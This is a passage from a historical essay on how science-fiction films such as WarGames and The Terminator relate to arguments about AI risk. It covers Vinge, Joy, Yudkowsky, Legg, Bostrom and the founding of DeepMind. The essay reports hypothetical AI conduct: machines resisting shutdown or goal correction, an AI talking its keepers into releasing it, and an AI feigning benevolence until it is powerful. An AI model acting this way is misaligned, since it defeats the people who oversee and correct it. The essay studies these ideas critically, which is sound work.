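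Both men made HAL something like a neurotic person, which the plot does not strictly need. HAL tells Bowman that the mission is too important for him to jeopardise, and a computer without feelings could act on the same reasoning, because it cannot complete a mission once disconnected. The philosopher Dennett argued that a killer needs purposes and beliefs, but not emotions, to be legally guilty of murder, and he thought that the chess computer Deep Blue already had simple purposes and beliefs. He argued that moral responsibility requires more, including beliefs about one's own beliefs, but HAL would be just as dangerous to Poole without it.

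### *WarGames*

In *WarGames* (1983), the US Air Force discovers during a drill that many of its officers will not launch their missiles. It replaces them with a computer called WOPR, which constantly runs simulated wars. David Lightman, a teenager searching by telephone for unreleased video games, breaks into the computer by accident and starts a game called Global Thermonuclear War. The game puts a simulated Soviet attack on the screens at NORAD, the command that watches for missiles heading for North America, and the officers think it is real. When David asks the computer whether this is a game or real, it answers, "What's the difference?"

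WOPR's only motive is to win the game. Its body is a cabinet of flashing lights in a bunker, and it acts through NORAD's screens and later through the missiles. The crisis lasts a few days, but only minutes remain at the end, as the computer works out the launch code one character at a time. The people survive because David makes WOPR play tic-tac-toe against itself. It learns that neither side can win if both play well, tries every nuclear strategy it knows with the same result, and gives up the war.

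### *The Terminator*

James Cameron's *The Terminator* (1984) begins in the ruins of Los Angeles in 2029, where a machine on tank tracks crushes a heap of human skulls. Kyle Reese, a soldier from that future, later explains that the military had built a defence computer, Skynet, and trusted it to run everything. It became intelligent, saw all people as a threat and "decided our fate in a microsecond". It started a nuclear war, and its machines hunted the survivors.

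By 2029 the survivors, led by John Connor, have beaten Skynet. As a last resort, Skynet sends a killer back to 1984 to murder Connor's mother, Sarah, before he is born. The killer, played by Arnold Schwarzenegger, is a metal skeleton covered in living flesh. A fire burns the flesh away, and the skeleton crawls after Sarah, one red eye still glowing, until she crushes it in a factory press.

As far as Reese knows, Skynet's motive is to remove a threat. Skynet has no visible body in the film, but the robot it sends has a memorable one. Skynet decides to exterminate humanity in a microsecond, but the war lasts for decades, and most of the film is a chase by car and on foot. People do surprisingly well against Skynet. They win the war, and a waitress destroys its most advanced machine.

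### The films beside Wiener's and Good's arguments

In September 2026, American public radio was still discussing films about killer AI, in a *Cineplexity* piece headlined with the claim that Hollywood "saw it coming" (Rivers, Nadworny and colleagues, 2026). Hollywood did repeat some of the earlier warnings, but unevenly.

WOPR has almost the same goal as Wiener's nuclear war machine of 1960, which also pursued victory as its programmers' rules defined it. Wiener argued that people could not count on such rules matching what they wanted, but the film's happy ending depends on that match. WOPR stops because its rules happen to treat a war that destroys both countries as one nobody wins. If the rules had given victory to the side with more missiles left, the computer might have found a winning strategy and launched.

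Skynet is hostile to people almost from the moment it can think. Wiener's and Good's warnings did not depend on a hostile machine, and the bottle factory in Wiener's example only followed its instructions. But a system can treat people as a threat without hating them. In the 1991 sequel, Skynet attacks after its operators panic and try to switch it off. That is a plausible motive for a machine with any goal, since being switched off would prevent it from reaching that goal. The red-eyed metal skeleton in *The Terminator* nevertheless makes it easy for viewers to see hatred.

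The Terminator's body is its largest departure from Wiener's and Good's arguments. Wiener's war machine needed only the authority to launch weapons, and Good's ultraintelligent machine gained its advantage by designing better machines. WOPR, the computer in *WarGames*, is much closer to both, although a cabinet with flashing lights makes a poorer illustration. Researchers have since run experiments on how pictures of the Terminator affect people's opinions of AI.

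Both films make machine speed less of a threat than Wiener did. WOPR's opponents have time to visit its inventor on an island and bring him back to argue with a general. Skynet thinks as fast as Wiener feared, but after its first microsecond it fights at a pace human soldiers can match. It also never has the intelligence explosion Good predicted. It builds better robots over the years, but people can still outwit it in 2029.

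This gives people a better chance against the machine in the films than in the arguments. Wiener and Good both put the decisive moment before anyone switched the machine on, when its makers chose its purpose or made it docile. A thriller needs a contest, so its machine has to be weak enough to lose. Audiences who judged the odds by these stories would be too optimistic about winning a war with a superintelligence, though they might also be too worried that one would happen. Neither film gives people much reason to want the machine, apart from a more reliable defence, so the benefit half of the dual-use framing is almost absent.

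### Reagan's question

The best-documented case of a computer film influencing government policy began on 4 June 1983, when President Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames* at Camp David. That date comes from The War Zone's *The Movie War Games Inspired President Reagan To Take Cybersecurity Seriously*. Four days later, at the White House with cabinet members and congressmen, he put down his index cards and asked whether anyone had seen the film. Nobody had, so he told them the plot in detail. The defence experts tried not to smile, according to The Loop's *An oral history of how the movie 'Wargames' inspired Ronald Reagan's cybersecurity policies* (2020). Reagan then asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether something like this could really happen.

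Vessey came back a week later. "Mr. President," he said, "the problem is much worse than you think," according to an extract from the journalist Fred Kaplan's book *Dark Territory* on the Barnes & Noble website. Fifteen months of memos, studies and working groups followed, and on 17 September 1984 Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145). It called for "a comprehensive and coordinated approach" to protecting the government's telecommunications and computer systems (quoted in Cold War Daily's *NSDD-145*, 2016). Nearly all the popular accounts of the meeting rely on Kaplan, so they do not confirm one another, and they differ on small points. For example, Davis (2016), in a review also titled *Dark Territory*, puts the screening at the White House.

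The film clearly prompted the president's question, which set officials to work, but the film did not teach the specialists anything. Kaplan (2016) explains that Vessey gave the question to Donald Latham, a Pentagon official who had been an analyst at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. Latham then became the directive's main author. The screenwriters of *WarGames* had consulted Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation who had warned in 1967 that computers connected to outside users could not keep secrets safely. Ware's warning therefore reached the president through a film, after years in which technical papers had failed to bring it to his attention.

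Reagan's government was also working on a related problem. In November 1983 Reagan signed NSDD-113, which dealt with foreign intelligence services intercepting officials' telephone and radio calls around Washington, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *NSDD-113 on Security of Government Communications*. He signed it five months after the screening, so it doesn't prove that the work started earlier, but the danger it describes does not appear in the film. Some directive on computer security would probably have followed eventually, but *WarGames* made it come sooner and gave it a president's backing.

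NSDD-145 put the NSA in charge of securing computers throughout the country, including those of businesses and private citizens, though the agency was not allowed to spy on Americans. Jack Brooks, a Democratic congressman from Texas, objected and got a law passed that overrode the directive.

Reagan asked whether an outsider could break into sensitive computers, which is a question about misuse and covers only half of the film. The other half concerns a learning machine that the military has put in charge of its missiles, which NSDD-145 did not address. The episode is good evidence that a film can influence policy, but it does not show that fear of a rogue machine influenced this one. Forty years later, an aide told a similar story about President Biden and a *Mission: Impossible* film.

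### Vinge's wall across the future

Vernor Vinge taught at San Diego State University and wrote science-fiction novels. He first published his idea of a technological "singularity" in *Omni* magazine in January 1983, according to his own *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. Ten years later he presented it at a NASA-sponsored symposium. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. Vinge said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

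Vinge's forecast rested mainly on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He wrote that it could fail if a single neuron did far more computing than most experts believed. The largest computers of 1992 might then be ten billion times too weak to match a brain, and hardware progress might level off before computers became powerful enough.

Vinge took the intelligence explosion from Good but thought Good had avoided its most disturbing consequence. A machine of the kind Good described would not be humanity's tool, Vinge wrote, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits. He did not think people could keep it locked up either, and asked his audience to imagine being confined to a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly. A year for the prisoner would be about 32 seconds for the masters, and over several of his own years the prisoner could surely find "helpful advice" that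 would lead them to open the door. This strengthens Wiener's argument from speed, because Vinge's machine uses the extra time to plan against its keepers. Vinge's argument also depends on the machine wanting to get out, which he, like Wiener in his passage on slavery, took for granted.

The alternative was to build rules into the machine, as in Isaac Asimov's robot stories. Vinge objected that rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less capable, so competitors would build a less restricted version. For the same reason, he thought a ban would only ensure that someone else built one first. He considered human extinction possible and was not sure it was the worst possible outcome.

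Vinge thought science-fiction writers had perhaps "felt the first concrete impact" of the prospect of superhuman intelligence. Writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to work out in detail what technology will do, had once set their galactic empires millions of years ahead. Now they found "an opaque wall across the future" much closer, because they could not imagine what minds greater than their own would do. This differs from the influence critics usually suspect, since Vinge's colleagues noticed the problem because they could not write the story. *The Terminator* avoids the difficulty by giving its superhuman computer fairly ordinary military ideas.

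### Joy's case for giving up research

Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, had read science fiction since high school and had never worried about robots. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay for *Wired* magazine, Joy (2000) dates his alarm to the autumn of 1998, when he met the inventor Ray Kurzweil in a hotel bar. Joy had thought that sentient robots belonged to fiction, but Kurzweil, whom he respected, convinced him that they might soon be possible.

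The passage that troubled Joy most appeared in Kurzweil's next book. It describes people handing more and more decisions to machines because machines decide better, until switching them off "would amount to suicide". Samuel Butler's scholar had made nearly the same argument in 1872. Joy discovered that the passage had been written by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people and badly injured a friend of Joy's. He called Kaczynski criminally insane but felt he had to answer his argument.

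Joy then remembered *The White Plague*, a novel in which a grieving biologist releases a disease, and the Borg, the part-machine species in *Star Trek*. He asked himself why such familiar disasters had not worried him before, and blamed the habit of accepting new technology without question. His experience complicates the idea that films frighten engineers, because an argument from a respected colleague changed his mind and the stories came to him only afterwards, as illustrations. He had known them for years, and they may even have reassured him by making the danger look fictional.

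Joy was writing about genetic engineering and nanotechnology as well as robots. He expected great benefits from them, including cures for most diseases and much longer lives. But he argued that the products of all three could copy themselves, whereas a bomb explodes only once. Small groups might also be able to cause a disaster with knowledge alone, without the rare materials and large facilities that nuclear weapons had required. He expected computers in 2030 to be a million times as powerful as those of 2000, enough to make an intelligent robot possible. He cited the philosopher John Leslie's estimate that the risk of human extinction, from all causes, was at least 30%.

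His remedy was "relinquishment", which meant limiting research into the most dangerous technologies and giving up certain kinds of knowledge. His model was the American decision to abandon biological weapons without waiting for other countries, followed by the international convention of 1972. He wanted inspections on an unprecedented scale and an oath for scientists like the one doctors take.

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention is a weaker precedent than Joy made it sound, because the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme. Joy admitted that checking commercial research would be even harder, and contrasted it with atomic energy, where he thought civilian and military work could reasonably be separated. The Acheson-Lilienthal report of 1946, which he praised, said almost the opposite. If even atomic energy was hard to divide into civilian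 and military work, a ban on dangerous AI research would need inspectors who could tell that research apart from ordinary software development.

Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, replied that the technologies were inevitable and called for ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. Dixon (2000), in *Manifest Technology*, reported on Joy's warning for a New Jersey paper that October under a headline that framed the future as "Star Trek or Terminator?", although Joy's essay never mentions the Terminator.

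Most of the people who later founded AGI companies agreed with Vinge and Kurzweil that the technology was inevitable, and concluded that careful people should build it. Joy thought responsibility might require an engineer to stop. He was still working to make software more reliable because he believed this made the world safer, but he wrote that he would be morally obliged to stop if he came to believe the opposite, and that he could now imagine such a day.

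## 2000 to 2014: AI safety writers reject film villains, and DeepMind is founded

### Yudkowsky changes his mind

One of the people Vinge persuaded was Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American teenager who was teaching himself about AI. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, Yudkowsky (1998) describes borrowing Vinge's *True Names* from a library and reading on page 47 that history would reach a place where "extrapolation breaks down and new models must be applied". He thought first that Vinge was right, and then that he now knew how he would spend the rest of his life. The sentence appeared in a science-fiction collection, but it is a claim about forecasting rather than part of a story.

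Yudkowsky had grown up in favour of technology. His essay *Raised in Technophilia* names *A Step Farther Out*, the science-fiction writer Jerry Pournelle's reply to people who feared famine and nuclear power, as a major influence on him at age nine. By 1998 he wanted superhuman intelligence to arrive even if it was fatal to humanity. He accepted that superhuman minds might take people apart for spare atoms, and asked whether it would be so horrible if humanity died "giving birth to something greater". He wrote that his dedication would be much the same whether he put the probability of such outcomes at 0% or 90%.

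In July 2000 Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, with two supporters, Brian and Sabine Atkins. According to *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, its official purpose until 2006 was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". "Friendly" was Yudkowsky's word for an AI with benevolent goals, and in 2001 he wrote a long technical proposal, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, on how to design one. The institute therefore thought about safety from the beginning, but as a feature of a machine it hoped to build soon.

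Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, writes that in late 2002 he concluded that the AI designs he had proposed in 1997 would have been deadly, so far as they were coherent enough to do anything. Until then he had believed that if humanity survived long enough to reach the Singularity, the result would be too intelligent to go wrong. He had also argued, as he later heard other AGI researchers argue, that anyone who paused to work on safety would lose to a competitor who did not care about it. He now saw that coming first was no protection. He "was not being graded on a curve", so even the most careful project in the world could kill everyone if it was not careful enough.

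He decided he had to say he was not ready to write code. He wrote that this lowered his status, because both the public and other AGI researchers respected people who had programs to show. One hostile commenter compared him to a man who plans to write the Great American Novel by thinking about it quietly all his life. The comparison is unkind but has some force, because there are few chances to find the errors in a theory of safe AI that is never tested in a working program.

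### The argument against fictional evidence

Yudkowsky complained that more than half the time he brought up advanced AI, the first thing he heard was a mention of *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. He called this mistake generalizing from fictional evidence. *Generalization From Fictional Evidence*, by Nesov, Ravid and steven0461, traces the phrase to a talk he gave in 2003. Yudkowsky (2007) makes the argument at length in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*.

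Yudkowsky argues that fiction is biased toward plots that entertain. He quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who pointed out that nobody makes films in which humanity suddenly goes extinct without warning. That may be much more probable than heroes driving off robot warriors, but it would not be much fun to watch. Yudkowsky adds that correcting for this bias would not make a story a forecast. A forecaster can divide the probability among several outcomes or admit to not knowing, but a novelist has to pick one outcome and fill it with detail. He illustrates this with a parody of a probabilistic novel, whose hero is armed with a titanium Space Sword (30%), an iron crowbar (20%) or a black disc from Stonehenge (45%).

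Adding detail to a story makes it more convincing but less likely to be true. In *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, an interview with Horgan, Yudkowsky describes an experiment at a 1982 forecasting congress. One group of experts estimated the probability that diplomatic relations with the Soviet Union would break down completely. Another group gave a higher probability to the same breakdown happening together with a Russian invasion of Poland. The two estimates can't both be right, because two events together are never more probable than either one alone.

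A person who starts from a film has also skipped most of the work of finding the right answer. Yudkowsky expresses this in bits, where one bit of evidence halves the number of possibilities. If advanced AI could turn out in 2^100 ways, 98 bits of evidence reduce these to four, and two more bits identify the correct one. Somebody who begins by asking whether AI will put people in capsules, as in *The Matrix*, has singled out one possibility without any of the 98 bits needed to justify considering it. The numbers are only illustrative, and the comparison treats the writer's choice of scenario as blind. That is too harsh on a writer like Vinge, who had thought hard about where computers were going. Yudkowsky allows for this by saying that an author's choice deserves some weight, depending on whether it reflected the author's real forecast.

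In 2008 Yudkowsky connected the influence of fiction with anchoring, people's tendency to make estimates close to a number they have just considered. Tversky and Kahneman had spun a wheel of fortune and asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below the number that came up. They then asked for an estimate. The median was 45% among people who saw the wheel stop at 65, and 25% among those who saw it stop at a low number. Later experiments found that even absurd anchors worked, and that people usually denied being influenced by them. Yudkowsky asked how much stronger the effect of a whole book or film must be. He thought journalists did not believe *The Terminator* but remembered it as something that had happened once and might happen again.

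The experiments on anchoring are good evidence about the effect of numbers, but applying them to films is a guess. In the wheel experiment, people's estimates move towards the number on the wheel. *The Terminator* doesn't give a probability of extinction, so it is not clear which way remembering the film would move an estimate. Some viewers may think of a nuclear war and raise their estimates, while others may think of a time-travelling robot and lower them.

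Yudkowsky also argued that an expert who opens by explaining why AI will not be like *The Terminator* still makes the film the subject. The audience thinks about marching robot armies and who will win, and is less likely to ask how many kinds of mind an AI could have, or how much depends on the way people build the first one. He compared this to a host introducing a gun-rights campaigner as a "shooting freak".

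Yudkowsky had himself treated fiction as evidence. During a discussion of whether brain implants would make people much more intelligent, somebody cited Tunç Blumenthal, a technologically advanced character in Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime* who does not seem very powerful. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that Tunç had lost most of his hardware and was crippled, then realised that he was defending a theory with details about a fictional character.

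*From Future Shock to Future Fatigue* (2008), a blog post critical of futurists, quotes a reader who called the rejection of science fiction the futurists' "latest gambit". The criticism is partly fair, because nobody has seen Yudkowsky's own alternative to the robot army either, a superintelligence that wins by "snapping nanotechnological fingers". By his own rule, that image is not evidence. His reasons for expecting such a machine may be good or bad, but a reader can examine them one at a time, which is difficult to do with a film.

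Yudkowsky told Horgan that AI in film was "universally awful", and that *Ex Machina* came closest to being an exception. But he never objected to fiction in general. He wrote it himself, and said that non-fiction conveys knowledge and fiction conveys experience.

### Indifference instead of malice

The institute argued that an AI could be dangerous without being malicious. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) attributes to science fiction the idea of a "robot rebellion", in which machines come to resent their low status. It argues that people need scarce resources to survive and that an AI may have other uses for those resources. According to the paper, a superintelligent machine could harvest all the available solar, chemical and nuclear energy, and people would probably die if it found a use for that energy that served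 its goals better than keeping them alive. In Yudkowsky's best-known version of the argument, the AI neither hates you nor loves you, but you are made of atoms that it can use for something else.

Wiener and Vinge had assumed that a machine would have wants of its own. The institute gave a reason that does not depend on human feelings. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more energy and materials, and impossible to reach if people destroy the machine. Yudkowsky and colleagues also concluded that an unsafe AI might imitate a benevolent one until it was powerful enough to stop pretending. Early good behaviour would then be weak evidence of safety.

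The argument requires a machine that tries to maximise some goal without limit. The paper predicts that many AI systems will develop in that direction, which is the premise sceptics have most reason to question. A machine that stops when it has done enough, or has no goals of its own, would have much less reason to use the atoms in people's bodies.

The institute also kept the hopeful half of the dual-use framing. Its paper says that AI more intelligent than people could help to eradicate diseases, reduce the long-term risk of nuclear war and make lives richer. It cites these benefits as an argument against Bill Joy's proposal to restrict the technology, because countries that signed a treaty would have so much to gain by breaking it. The institute preferred to work on AI whose good motives would survive as it rewrote itself. Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people,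 because he does not want people to die. An AI with good goals should refuse to change them for the same reason, but an AI with slightly wrong goals would have the same reason to refuse a correction.

### The case for the Terminator comparison

Skluug, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people who try to do good as efficiently as possible, thinks AI safety advocates should stop denying that their concerns resemble *The Terminator*. The serious worry, in skluug's view, is that people may build AI that is more powerful than they are and may not share their goals, which is also what the film is about. Skluug thinks an honest expert should say that, apart from the time travel, the threat in the film is real.

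skluug gives examples of experts who say no. In 2021 the journalist Matt Yglesias played a clip from *Terminator 2* on a podcast and asked his guest, the reporter Kelsey Piper, whether that was for real. She answered that AI risk did not look much like *Terminator*, and that stories in which robots "develop a deep loathing for humanity" had damaged work on the problem. In 2018 Yudkowsky said that everyone involved was annoyed with journalists who put a picture of the Terminator on every article.

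skluug points out that the film's account of Skynet does not mention hatred. Skynet attacks to protect itself, which is close to what the institute expected of a machine with almost any goal. skluug concedes that the film barely portrays superintelligence and shows people fighting the machines on fairly even terms, but argues that advocates should therefore say the real danger is worse than *Terminator*. Telling people it is different and then describing machines that exterminate humanity, skluug argues, will only confuse them.

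This rightly corrects a common mistake about the film, but the resemblance is incomplete, even in motive. Skynet attacks people because they threaten it, so a viewer might conclude that a machine would leave people alone if they left it alone. The institute argued that people would die even if they posed no threat, because the machine would have a use for what they need. Skynet also attacks at once, while the institute warned of a machine that would behave well for as long as that was useful. A viewer who took Skynet as a guide would watch for early hostility, which such a machine would not show.

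skluug is less convincing on why such stories exist. The post argues that they are popular because their premises are plausible. Ghost stories are popular too, and a good plot needs only a premise that an audience will accept for two hours. The resemblance between a film and an argument does not make the argument any stronger, and here Yudkowsky is right even if every detail of the film is accurate.

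They also disagree about what to say to the public. skluug cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who credits two asteroid films of 1998, *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*, with helping to win support for the search for dangerous asteroids. But Ord says people had by then also seen news coverage of a comet hitting Jupiter. The films drew attention to something astronomers could observe, and Ord was not optimistic about repeating the success with other risks. Neither Yudkowsky nor skluug tested how audiences respond to the comparison.

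Piper's answer fits both of their arguments. The clip shaped the discussion, as Yudkowsky would have predicted, and she used her reply to reject the idea of robots that hate people. But her denial also misdescribed the film. The institute had the same difficulty in 2010, when it introduced its argument about resources by rejecting the idea of a robot rebellion, against Yudkowsky's own advice from three years earlier. An expert who is asked about the film can hardly refuse to discuss it, but it would be more accurate to say that Skynet's motive is roughly right and that the long war against it is the fantasy.

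### Why Shane Legg helped to found DeepMind

Shane Legg, a New Zealand computer scientist, was one of the people who replied to Yudkowsky's confession in 2008. According to a 2023 profile in TIME, Legg was working as a software engineer when he read Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and estimated a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028. He took the estimate seriously enough to go back to university in 2003, and wrote a doctoral thesis called *Machine Super Intelligence*. Much the same forecasts from Kurzweil had alarmed Bill Joy, who concluded that some research should stop.

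In his comment, Legg objected to solving Friendliness first and building AGI afterwards. He argued that anyone who worked on safety without a concrete design for the machine would probably miss important things. He also argued that safety would take longer to solve than the first powerful AGI would take to build, so people who waited were unlikely to be first. Another commenter replied that there was no point in reaching AGI sooner unless you knew your plan would lead to a good outcome.

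Legg's first objection is the stronger one. Engineers cannot test a safety measure without some idea of the system it is for, and much of the later safety research has consisted of experiments on working AI systems. His second objection partly undermines his own position. If safety takes longer than AGI, a careful company that wins the race will also reach AGI before anyone knows how to make it safe. Winning would help only if the company could then stop and wait, or could learn enough while building AGI to make it safe. Legg seems to have expected the latter, and in 2023 he told TIME that he saw a 70% chance of solving the problem by 2028.

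In 2009 Legg met Demis Hassabis at University College London, where both were researchers. Hassabis was a neuroscientist and former video-game designer who admired the science fiction of Iain M. Banks. In 2010 they founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman, a childhood friend of Hassabis and a progressive activist. According to TIME, their mission was to develop AGI and use it to solve humanity's problems. Legg began telling job applicants how soon AGI might come and how dangerous it could be, partly to see their reactions, and many found it "completely bonkers".

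Peter Thiel, DeepMind's largest early investor, had a different worry. According to *DeepMind and Google*, he provided £1.4 million of the company's first £2 million. At the 2009 Singularity Summit, the Singularity Institute's annual conference, he had said that his greatest fear was that the Singularity would take too long, because the world needed new technology to avoid economic decline. DeepMind could therefore attract both people who feared AGI and people who were impatient for it. Legg's 2008 comment does not mention a company, so it is only indirect evidence of his reasons for starting one, but it is the clearest statement of his thinking from that time.

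### Legg's 2011 interview

A year after DeepMind was founded, Legg answered emailed questions for LessWrong, the discussion site that Yudkowsky had started. The interviewer wanted to know what researchers thought about the risks of AI. Legg repeatedly pointed out that the questions called for more precise answers than anyone could give.

The interviewer first asked Legg for the years by which human-level machine intelligence would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing, assuming that no war or other disaster stopped progress. He gave 2018, 2028 and 2050. People usually quote the middle date, which doesn't show the 32-year range of his estimates. Legg told TIME in 2023 that he had not changed his mind about 2028.

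The interviewer then asked for the probability of human extinction as a result of "badly done AI". Legg replied that it depended on the definitions. He thought that humans would probably go extinct eventually and that technology would likely play a part, but that there was a big difference between extinction within a year of human-level AI and extinction within a million years. For extinction within a year, he said, "I don't know. Maybe 5%, maybe 50%." He added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. People who quote the range as Legg's probability of doom tend to leave out the interviewer's condition that the AI is badly done. It is unclear whether Legg had that condition in mind or was answering more generally.

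He considered prolonged suffering unlikely. He thought that if a superintelligent machine decided to get rid of people, it would do so efficiently. His reply was consistent with the institute's description of a machine without malice.

Legg was more cautious about the intelligence explosion than Good had been. He suspected that the human team who understood the first human-level system would raise it well above the human level, and that the machine would begin to improve itself only after that. Further progress, he thought, "could be very fast, could be impossible", because even an ideal algorithm might gain less and less from extra computing power, a possibility Good's 1965 argument did not address.

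Legg, a founder of a very small company that was trying to build AGI, named AI as his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered pathogen close behind, though he said he knew little about the latter. He wanted much more money for the problem, but warned that money might even make things worse. He thought the main obstacle was cultural, because too few people were aware of the risk. But he also thought awareness could be a "double edged sword", because by the time mainstream researchers began to worry, large companies or governments might "start to secretly panic" and begin an arms race.

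Legg suggested that human-level AI would be near when a machine could learn a very wide range of games from raw perception and transfer what it understood from one game to another. DeepMind soon became known for a program that taught itself to play Atari video games. The program met only part of Legg's test because it had to learn each game from the beginning.

### Google's purchase and the ethics board

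Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for $600 million. Hassabis later said he had made an internal ethics committee a condition of the sale, as Android Authority reported, and DeepMind also refused to let anyone use its technology for weapons. According to a LessWrong book review of Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026), a history of DeepMind, Suleyman was the most eager of its leaders to press Google for the committee. The sale also alarmed Elon Musk, whose quarrel with Google's co-founder Larry Page over AI later helped bring about OpenAI.

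Google did not announce the board. The public learned of it from a leak to the news site *The Information* and knew almost nothing else about it. Within days, Lin and Selinger (2014), in *Inside Google's Mysterious Ethics Board*, asked whether Google was building an unstoppable robot army, wanted "something like Skynet", or had simply bought DeepMind to improve its search engine. The question about robots was reasonable, because Google had bought seven robotics companies the previous December. Skynet entered the discussion because people had so few facts. The name made readers think of military robots, although Legg had mentioned no robots in 2011.

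Hassabis said the board members' names would stay private until there could be a "calm and collected debate", according to the technology writer Dan Isacsson. Three years after the sale, The Guardian reported that DeepMind had consistently refused to say who was on the board, what it discussed, or whether it had ever officially met. The newspaper had asked DeepMind and Google several times and received one answer on the record.

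Outsiders therefore had no way to judge whether the board restrained anybody. The Guardian describes its purpose as ensuring that nobody abused the technology. Like DeepMind's refusal of military work, that purpose addressed misuse, whereas Legg's main fear was loss of control. The board may also have discussed loss of control, since its name included "safety", but no public record shows that it did.

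### How Business Insider reported Legg's answers

In December 2014, a profile of Hassabis in *MIT Technology Review* prompted other outlets to write about the board. Business Insider's *Google Has An Internal Committee To Discuss Its Fears* (2014) added material from Legg's interview.

The article says that "worryingly", Legg "thinks the team's advances could be what finishes off the human race". Legg had not said this. He was answering a question about badly made AI in general, and never mentioned DeepMind or its work. As evidence, the article quotes his remark that human extinction will probably occur and that technology will likely play a part. It leaves out his next sentence, which makes a remark about the very distant future read like a prediction about Google. The missing sentence begins with "But" and explains how much depends on whether extinction comes within a year or within a million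 years.

The article next reports that Legg considers AI the "no.1 risk for this century". This is accurate apart from a small change in wording, but it omits that Legg ranked an engineered pathogen second. The article also does not date the interview, so readers would not know that Legg gave it three years earlier, before Google owned the company.

The article's most surprising omission is "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", Legg's only estimate of the chance of extinction soon after human-level AI. The upper figure is far more frightening than anything the article prints, so an editor who only wanted to scare people would have used it. The article instead prints a confident sentence about extinction and leaves out Legg's warning that nobody had a good estimate. That sentence makes him sound more certain than he was and attributes to him a claim he had not made.

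Fiction played at most a small part in the distortion. The article mentions no film, though it describes Stephen Hawking and Musk as worried that "robots" might decide to exterminate humans. Most of the distortion came from ordinary journalistic habits, such as cutting a quotation short and tying an old remark to the week's news. The article also gave more attention to AI's possible benefits than *The Terminator* did. It reports Hassabis's hope that AI would speed up the fight against disease, and his remark that "we're still playing Atari games currently".

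### Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and the sparrows

In 2014 Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher whom Yudkowsky had quoted on films, published *Superintelligence*, which argues that an intelligence explosion could leave people in the position of gorillas, whose survival now depends on a more intelligent species. Bostrom had been writing about the subject since the 1990s, at first mainly for transhumanists, who hope to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing and death. In *The Doomsday Invention*, a profile for *The New Yorker*, Khatchadourian (2015) judges that the book's contribution was to apply the rigour of analytic philosophy to ideas from the margins of academic thought.

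Bostrom's *Superintelligence* became a *New York Times* best-seller. Musk recommended it on Twitter and wrote that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes", and Bill Gates recommended it too. Earlier warnings had mostly reached specialists or readers who already liked the subject. Bostrom wrote as an Oxford professor and told readers that many of his points were probably wrong.

Most AI researchers were unconvinced. A few years earlier, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of their main professional association, had gathered a group of them at Asilomar in California to consider the long-term consequences of their work. Horvitz had known I. J. Good, and was amused to see outsiders study Good's paper like a Bible when Good himself called many of his ideas "partly baked". According to Khatchadourian, the group was mostly sceptical about an intelligence explosion and preferred to focus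 on nearer-term problems. David McAllester, who led the long-term panel, was uncomfortable claiming to be 99% certain that people were safe for fifty years. After the book appeared, Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, dismissed the fear as a "Frankenstein complex", so the sceptics too were using a comparison with fiction in place of an argument.

Bostrom's case for caring about extinction depends on an extremely hopeful view of the future. One of his calculations, retold by Khatchadourian, assumes a 1% chance that vast numbers of digital minds will one day flourish across the universe. Reducing the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of one per cent would then be worth a hundred billion times as much as saving a billion people. That reduction is 10^-20, or 10^-22 after multiplying by the 1% chance. To get the 10^20 lives in Bostrom's answer,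 the future has to contain about 10^42 minds. Khatchadourian speaks of "trillions", which would give far less than one life. Almost all of the result comes from the assumed size of a population that, like Skynet, nobody has observed. But Bostrom states his assumption as a number, so readers can change it and see how the result changes.

He told Khatchadourian that serious academics stayed away from the subject because they did not want to be associated with the "cranks", popular media and science fiction that had traditionally occupied it. He disliked science fiction that tried to impress readers with "wow" ideas, and wanted reasons to change his estimates. His wife teased him about the Terminator and the robot army.

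Even so, *Superintelligence* opens with a story. A flock of sparrows decides to find an owl's egg and raise the owl to protect and advise them. One sparrow, Scronkfinkle, suggests first learning how to tame an owl. The others reply that finding an egg will be hard enough, and fly off to look for one. The few who stay behind find it very difficult to study taming without an owl to practise on, and worry that the flock will return with an egg before they have an answer. Bostrom leaves the fable unfinished and dedicates the book to Scronkfinkle and his followers.

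Readers are unlikely to mistake the sparrow fable for a forecast, so it avoids the worst of the problems Yudkowsky complained about. It also depicts the danger more fairly than most films do. The owl does not hate sparrows and might be very useful to them, but the flock makes the mistake of putting off the hard problem of taming it until after they have it. The sparrows who stay behind have to work on taming without an owl, just as Legg found it difficult to work on safety without a concrete machine.

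The fable favors Bostrom's view. Every reader knows that owls eat small birds, so the danger seems obvious before he has argued for it. If the sparrows had wanted to raise a goose, Scronkfinkle would have seemed merely nervous. Bostrom and the researchers at Asilomar disagreed about whether a superintelligent machine would be as dangerous by default as an owl is to sparrows.

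## 2014 to 2018: OpenAI is founded on hope and fear

### Musk, the Terminator and the demon

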